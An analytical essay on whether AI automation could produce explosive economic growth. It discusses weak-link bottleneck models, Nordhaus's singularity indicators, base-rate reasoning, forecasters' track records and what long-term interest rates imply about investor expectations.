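The fast simulation starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so it already fits the present poorly. Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect reality to be a mix of the two.

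### Whether automation can outrun the bottleneck

A slow task stops limiting growth once a machine can do it. Davidson and colleagues can therefore accept that bottlenecks exist and still conclude that growth could be explosive, as long as automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

In Jones and Tonetti's equations, if capital's share of income stays stable and σ is 0.3, output per worker grows each year by about 1.4 times the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over. Growth of 20% a year therefore requires machines to take over about 14% of those tasks annually, or about half of them every five years. Machines would take about 40 years to take over half at the rate estimated for American business since 1950, and about 17 years at the computer industry's rate.

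Growth could also accelerate sharply for a time even if the weak links were permanent. Suppose AI took over three quarters of the tasks people do now and never managed the rest. If the displaced workers could do the remaining tasks and the machines' output kept pace, output per worker would rise about sevenfold, or nearly three doublings. Over 50 years, that is growth of 4% a year. Over ten years, it is about 22% a year, enough to count as a break in the growth record even though growth would later slow.

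Automation has not moved nearly that fast in the past, so the optimists need a reason to expect it to speed up. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out what is new about AI. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task, whereas companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are. The single stock also means that AI cannot speed up AI research in particular in the model. Coey adds that AI may make research itself more productive, which a model fitted to decades of older data cannot capture.

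The point about incentives is strong, since weak links are by definition what everyone is short of. But high rewards don't guarantee quick success. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which engineers have worked on for more than 20 years since the American government's 2005 race for driverless vehicles. Coey also proposes adding "digital workers" to the model, while conceding that extensions are much easier to suggest than to build. This addition would change less than it seems to, because machines in the model can already replace people completely at any task they are good enough to do. The outcome depends on whether AI becomes good enough at many tasks at once.

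Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that AI will improve at many tasks at once. Earlier machines each did one narrow job, so engineers had to start again for the next, but systems that learn generally can apply what they learn from one task to another. The blogger expects robots to match a typical human worker around 2030 and the economy to grow by at least 30% a year by 2040. After that, limits such as energy would replace human labour as the weak link.

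This is the most direct challenge to Jones and Tonetti, whose data end between 2017 and 2023. If it is right, the past rate of automation is a poor guide to the next 20 years. But the evidence is much better for office work than for physical work. Bayesian Investor relies heavily on METR's measurements of the software tasks that AI can complete, and assumes the same trend will hold for physical tasks. Jones and Tonetti's examples of hard tasks include calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Before robots can affect national output through such work, they have to do it reliably and cheaply, and factories have to build millions of them.

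Automating physical production may matter more for growth than automating research. Trammell and Korinek find that growth would rise sharply if machines could do all production, including making more machines, even with people still doing the research. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches an optimistic result about the spread of automation. In its model, machines improve by learning from data, and they eventually take over every task if the tasks are poor enough substitutes for one another. Bottlenecks speed up the process, in that machine productivity on the next task keeps pace with the rest. But the model reaches full automation only in the limit, which could be decades or centuries away.

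### Land, energy and regulation

Even an economy without human labour would need materials and permission to use them. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, points out that AI cannot create more land or natural resources. Slow political and organisational change could also hold back growth.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu assess about a dozen such objections. They also argue that growth would accelerate if AI replaced labour, because labour is the one major input that rich economies can't expand by spending more. This argument resembles Jones's point about research.

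According to Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, which summarises the review, physical limits are too distant to prevent explosive growth. Energy use could grow 1,000-fold, and cities could spread over roughly 100 times more land. These figures address the worry about an early ceiling better than the worry about speed, because a country with room for a thousand times more power stations would still need time to build them.

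Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation more seriously, because governments can find and inspect the large computing centres that advanced AI needs. They also consider the possibility that AI will be too unreliable to work without supervision. Having to keep people involved in a quarter of all tasks could plausibly prevent explosive growth, if those tasks were strong complements to the others. The even odds they give to such growth this century therefore depend partly on political choices and on how reliable AI becomes, neither of which growth theory can estimate.

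Forecasts for the next decade are far lower. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes how the economist Daron Acemoglu combined estimates of which tasks AI can affect with estimates of the cost savings. As Jones and Tonetti report, he concluded that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his assumptions and got 0.7 points. These calculations cover a limited set of tasks over a limited period, so they are weak evidence about what happens if AI can eventually do nearly everything.

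### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) examines what economic data would look like if an explosion in growth were on its way. It also starts with substitution. The cost of computing fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, but consumers still need food, and factories still need labour, energy and materials. If information can easily replace these inputs, so that the elasticity of substitution (σ) is above 1, the economy shifts towards the part that improves fastest, and growth accelerates. If σ is below 1, progress in computing eventually stops mattering.

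Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation in which machines become 10% more productive each year and σ is 1.25. Growth speeds up even though the pace of innovation is constant, because a growing share of income goes to machines.

His first test used data on American spending on 89 kinds of goods and services between 1929 and 2012. When goods became relatively cheap, people generally spent a smaller share of their money on them, which means σ is below 1 for consumers. Demand was therefore not shifting the economy towards its fastest-improving products.

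Nordhaus then examined six more indicators, which *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of his paper, summarises.

| Indicator | Expected before a singularity | Nordhaus's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | speeds up | slowing down |
| Capital's share of income | approaches 100% | rising, but about a century away |
| Price of capital goods | falls quickly | falling slowly, except for computers |
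| Capital stock relative to output | rises | falling slowly |
| Information technology's share of capital | becomes dominant | rising, but more than a century away |
| Wage growth | speeds up | slowing down |

Four indicators pointed the wrong way or barely moved, and the other two were moving too slowly for a singularity before 2100.

More recent figures don't clearly change the result. In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share of private business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. At that pace, the share would take about another 150 years to reach 100%. The boom in data centres is probably raising computing's share of the capital stock, as Nordhaus would expect before a singularity. But productivity, the most important indicator, has not clearly taken off. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published in November 2026, the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity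 gains from AI "debatable and not large".

The tests give little warning of a growth explosion, however. They are designed to detect one in which machines gradually earn nearly all income. In the central version of Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation, machines keep taking over new tasks and growth explodes while capital's share of income stays near its present level, so Nordhaus's second indicator would not detect the explosion at all. Slow-moving averages from before 2017 are also weak evidence about a technology whose main advances came later.

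### What AI has added so far

In software development, AI has so far increased coding much more than it has increased finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to a September article from MIT Sloan.

The weak-link formula can reproduce these figures. If coding made up 36% of the work behind a release and σ were 0.5, 2.8 times as much coding would produce 30% more releases. Even unlimited coding would raise releases by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and find customers. This match does not prove that weak links are the cause, since part of the extra activity may merely be longer code. If AI agents also learn to test and design products, the 36% will grow, the limit will rise, and today's ratio of code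 to releases will no longer apply.

Furman estimates that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small for such a large investment boom because most of the money goes on imports. His estimate rises to about 0.6% when he includes the extra spending that came with rising share prices.

These are mainly effects of spending on AI, and a railway or housing boom would raise GDP in the same way. They could disappear if investors lost confidence, even if the technology kept improving. They are also weak evidence of what the data centres will eventually produce. AI could contribute little to GDP today even in an economy heading for explosive growth, as in Christiano's example of an automated sector that grows fast but is still a small part of output.

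The share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year would be a better sign of which side is right. A lasting rise from 2% to 10% or more would support the optimists well before the effect appeared in GDP. However, Jones and Tonetti's data on this rate are based on ChatGPT's estimates and end in 2023, before AI agents could do much work on their own.

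## How far past trends can support a forecast of a break

Without up-to-date figures on how fast machines are taking over tasks, many forecasters rely on the long record of growth. They take the outside view, which means predicting from how similar cases turned out rather than from the details of the present one. A builder, for example, can estimate how long a kitchen will take by looking up how long the last 50 took. But the world has only one economy, and its history contains several sets of comparison cases that lead to different forecasts.

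### Which past to compare with

Income per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years, which suggests that steady growth will continue, but growth in world output has sped up enormously over 10,000 years, which suggests that it could speed up again. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, thinks one theory can explain both records, because more output used to lead to more people and more ideas until families became smaller. The summary published by Open Philanthropy adds that even in the leading countries, growth in income per person has accelerated over the past 300 years. The growth rate looks steady only from the late nineteenth century.

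Holden Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* uses two charts of world output to show how the starting date affects the forecast a trend suggests. On a logarithmic scale, output since 1950 looks like a straight line, which a reader naturally extends. When the chart starts in 5000 BC, the line turns almost vertical at the end, and steady growth no longer seems the obvious forecast. Karnofsky calls the long chart the whole story and the short one a tiny slice of it. But the long chart relies on ancient figures that are partly guesswork, and most of it describes farming societies, whose growth had different causes.

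Past civilisations suggest a third forecast, decline. The agrarian states that Turchin and Nefedov studied repeatedly went from expansion to crisis, so there are more cases of decline than of breaks. But these states are a poor match for the world economy, because their crises came when population growth strained the food supply, and because a collapse in one region left others free to grow. The second reason is weaker now, since a war or pandemic can disrupt production almost everywhere.

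To choose between these comparisons, a forecaster needs a theory of what causes growth. If growth depends on the number of human researchers, the last 150 years are the best guide. If AI can do research, the better comparison may be the period when more output still led to more inventors. But whether AI can do research is a detail of the present case, and the outside view was meant to leave such details aside.

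### A steady stretch, counted two ways

A simple calculation shows how much a long period without a break should count against another one. Suppose someone starts with even odds between two hypotheses. Under the first, breaks recur at random, with an average wait as long as the one between farming and industry. Under the second, industry was the last break. If w is the average wait and q the length of the quiet period since industry, the chance of so long a quiet period is e^(−q/w) under the first hypothesis and 100% under the second. Bayes' rule then gives

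probability that breaks recur = e^(−q/w) / (1 + e^(−q/w))

In Hanson's fit, farming became dominant in about 4900 BCE. World output doubled about 7.5 times in the roughly 6,700 years from then to 1820. It has doubled about seven times since, and at 3% a year it would double 3.2 more times by 2100.

| | Counting in years | Counting in doublings of output |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait, if breaks recur | 6,700 | 7.5 |
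| Quiet period since 1820 | 206 | 7 |
| Chance of so long a quiet period, if breaks recur | 97% | 39% |
| Probability that breaks recur | falls from 50% to 49% | falls from 50% to 28% |
| Chance of a break by 2100, if breaks recur | 1.1% | 34% |
| Overall chance of a break by 2100 | 0.5% | 10% |

The estimated probability of another break this century is eighteen times as high when time is counted in doublings of the economy as when it is counted in years. The economy now doubles so quickly that the rest of this century would contain over 40% as many doublings as the whole period between the beginnings of farming and industry. This raises the probability even though the quiet period since the last break, counted in doublings, is substantial evidence against another. In years, that period is too short to matter, but a break this century is still very unlikely.

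Doublings are the better unit if a break requires accumulated knowledge, tools and people. Years would be better if breaks depended on something like climate, which does not change faster when the economy grows faster. The first seems more plausible for industry, so 10% is a better rough answer than 0.5%. That 10% depends heavily on starting with even odds that breaks recur, and someone who began 80% sure would get 21%. The average wait is based on a single case, but any wait from 3 to 15 doublings gives an answer between about 6% and 10%. The calculation also treats the rise in growth between 1820 and 1960 as a continuing effect of the industrial break. Starting the quiet period in 1960 instead raises the answer to 14%.

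In another report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson applied a more general version of this reasoning to the arrival of human-level AI. As Epoch AI explains, the method treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success in the next trial, after n failures, at 1/(n + 2). By this rule, the researchers who founded the field in 1956 should have expected even odds of success in the first year.

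Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance that the first trial succeeds. If it is 1 in 300, then 65 years of failure lower it only to 1 in 365, because failure was already expected. The forecaster also has to decide how firmly to hold that first estimate, when the trials began and what counts as a trial. These choices are debatable, but stating them lets critics see which one produces the forecast.

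### Does every generation think it is special?

Sceptics often object that people in every age have thought their own time exceptional. Predictions of an imminent break would be common whether or not one was coming, so their popularity is very weak evidence that one is. The failed forecast of a break in population growth in 2026 shows that even a forecast that fits past data well can be weak evidence.

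The objection doesn't rule out breaks. Farming and industry did change the growth rate, and some generations lived through those changes. In a short post for Open Philanthropy, Davidson argues that, without a deeper understanding of what drives growth, it would be strange to rule out a further increase. People can also miss a break that has already begun. Malthus published his theory of population in 1798, after the industrial revolution had started, and it described earlier centuries much better than the two that followed.

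The present is also measurably unusual. At 3% growth, world output doubles in 23 years, whereas in Hanson's farming mode it took about 900. Karnofsky also gives a less reliable measure: Isaac Asimov's chronology of science and discovery begins in 4 million BC, but 553 of its 654 pages cover the time after 1500. Karnofsky concedes that reference books may favour the recent past, which is also the problem with the milestone lists. The growth figures are better evidence, but they show only that a break has already happened, not that our generation will see another.

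### Why present growth cannot last

Karnofsky argues that growth at today's rate must end eventually. At 2% a year, the economy would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size after 8,200 years. By a generous estimate, our galaxy contains 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time. Each atom would therefore have to support about six economies the size of today's. Karnofsky also cites a calculation that energy would run out sooner, because energy use growing by 2.3% a year would require the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

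Karnofsky wrote a second post, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, in response to readers who objected that life can get better without using more material. They are right that economic value is not proportional to weight, since a better film needs no more atoms than a bad one. But even if every atom could support a billion billion times as much value as in his first calculation, 2% growth could continue for only 2,100 years longer than in that calculation.

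The argument rules out permanent growth at 2%, but it doesn't determine what happens before the economy reaches physical limits. Growth might fade, as Jones expects if the population stops growing, or a catastrophe might end it. Karnofsky thinks growth could also speed up before reaching those limits. An economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for about 20.

It also provides very little information about timing. If the present rate were equally likely to end in any of the next 82 centuries, the chance of it ending in a given century would be about 1.2%, including endings in which growth slows. The case for a break this century therefore has to depend on Karnofsky's reasons for leaning towards acceleration, which are the historical curve and the possibility of AI that does the work of human minds.

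### How well have forecasters done?

A forecaster's record is another kind of evidence, but the score depends on who grades the predictions. In 2010 Kurzweil graded 147 of his own predictions and counted 127, or 86%, as correct or essentially correct. Outside volunteers who assessed his predictions for 2009 found about as many wrong as right.

Volunteers assessed 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that they judged 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and could not decide on the rest. Many of the clearest failures concerned virtual reality. For example, he predicted that phone calls would routinely include convincing three-dimensional images.

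The wording of Kurzweil's predictions explains part of the gap between his grades for them and other people's. A commenter in *Assessing Kurzweil*, a discussion of the earlier exercise, notes that only charitable readers will count a vague prediction as basically true. The commenter adds that misunderstandings count against Kurzweil, because a statement he never meant to make will usually be false. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* also found his record hard to score.

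His predictions were much less accurate at 20 years than at 10, which is a reason for caution about a singularity date that he set 40 years ahead. But most of his predictions can still come true after their deadline. A count of hits also gives a trivial prediction the same weight as a bold one. In 1999 he expected computers to pass for human in conversation by 2029, which seemed far more extravagant then than it does now.

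More recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. In October, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

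| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

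The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey.

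These misses are less independent than they look. Todd attributes many of his own to one question, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, and a forecaster who got that wrong would be too low on almost every test. Not everyone was too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, against an actual score of 40.7%. The same respondents were too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills (62% forecast, 82% actual), and on a test of simple computer tasks (60% forecast, 72.6% actual). "Almost everyone" in Todd's title is therefore an exaggeration, but overestimates were rare.

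The record is much less informative about economic growth. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. People who were badly wrong about benchmarks could be right about the economy because a model's test score can rise from 30% to 90% in a year, while firms still have to reorganise their work and people still do the slow tasks. Revenue is more closely related to growth than test scores are, but $100 billion is less than 0.1% of world output. No break in growth has occurred while forecasters were tracking their accuracy, so nobody has had the chance to show skill at predicting one. Recent experience is a good reason to raise forecasts of AI capabilities, but only an indirect reason to raise forecasts of GDP.

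### What interest rates can reveal

Investors also bet their own money on forecasts of growth. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real (after-inflation) interest rates would rise sharply if investors expected a break. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have little reason to save now and would rather borrow, so lenders can demand a higher rate. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, so that expectation would raise rates too. Share prices are harder to interpret, because extinction would make shares worthless and higher interest rates can offset the effect of higher profits.

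The simplest version of the theory is

real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly risk of extinction

where γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. Chow and colleagues tested the link to growth with inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and with inflation forecasts from 89 countries. Higher long-term rates went with faster growth later. The bond record is only 20 to 30 years long in most cases, and nothing in it resembles the 30% annual growth that they take as their definition of transformative AI.

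The size of the effect depends on how confident investors are. Suppose impatience is 1%, γ is 1 and normal growth is 2%, so the real rate is 3%. Investors then consider a scenario in which growth jumps to 30% in 20 years and stays there for the last ten years of a 30-year bond.

| Probability investors give the jump | Real rate on the 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
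| 90% | 9.2% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

The rate responds so weakly at first because a bond's price averages over possible futures, and the bond is still valuable if growth stays normal. A 10% chance of extinction before the bond matures would likewise add only about 0.35 percentage points. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect a break, but poor evidence that they consider one impossible. Halperin accepts a similar limit in the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March. He thinks the test counts against 30% growth soon, but that an expected rise to 5% would be hard to detect.

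When Halperin spoke, the 30-year real rate in the United States was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within the historical range. By 23 November it had reached 3.19%, and the ten-year rate was 2.78%, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report. Those two figures imply an average real rate of about 3.4% from 2036 to 2056. If investors were sure of 30% growth in those years, the rate would be closer to 30%.

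The recent rise is about as large as a new 10% chance of a break would produce, but it has more ordinary explanations. *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) reports American inflation of 3.8% in October and an expected central bank rate increase in December. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows that real interest rates jumped after the tariffs of April 2025 and after the start of the war between the United States and Iran. AI may also contribute without any break in growth, since companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres. A Reuters columnist suggests bond markets may be responding to this spending.

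Direct tests of AI news have found the opposite of what the theory predicts. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied American government bond yields around 30 major model releases from November 2022 to December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In the simple theory, this means good news about AI made investors expect slower consumption growth, or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance.

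Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, reached a similar result with estimates of the natural rate, the real interest rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. The natural rate has risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day windows around AI news. Such short windows would miss gradual changes in investors' expectations. Still, expectations about AI don't seem to explain the rise.

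Interest rates could fall even when investors expect faster growth, for several reasons. If the gains from AI go mainly to wealthy people who save a lot, their savings push rates down. Faster growth also raises tax revenue and makes government debt safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* estimates that an extra 0.1 points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of American government debt and could lower its interest rates by about 0.7 points. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes the more basic objection that economic growth can take different forms. If growth brings mostly new kinds of products, for example, people may still value an extra dollar highly when they are richer. Andrews and Farboodi can't tell which explanation is right. Any of them would make the level of interest rates a less reliable sign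 of what investors expect from AI, at least for moderate increases in growth.

Chow and colleagues originally argued that either transformative AI is decades away or markets badly underestimate how soon it will come. Todd's review makes the second possibility easier to believe, since forecasters with excellent records underestimated how soon AI's capabilities would arrive. Investors who are sure the market is wrong can bet on higher interest rates by selling long-term bonds, but they profit only when other investors change their minds, which could take many years.
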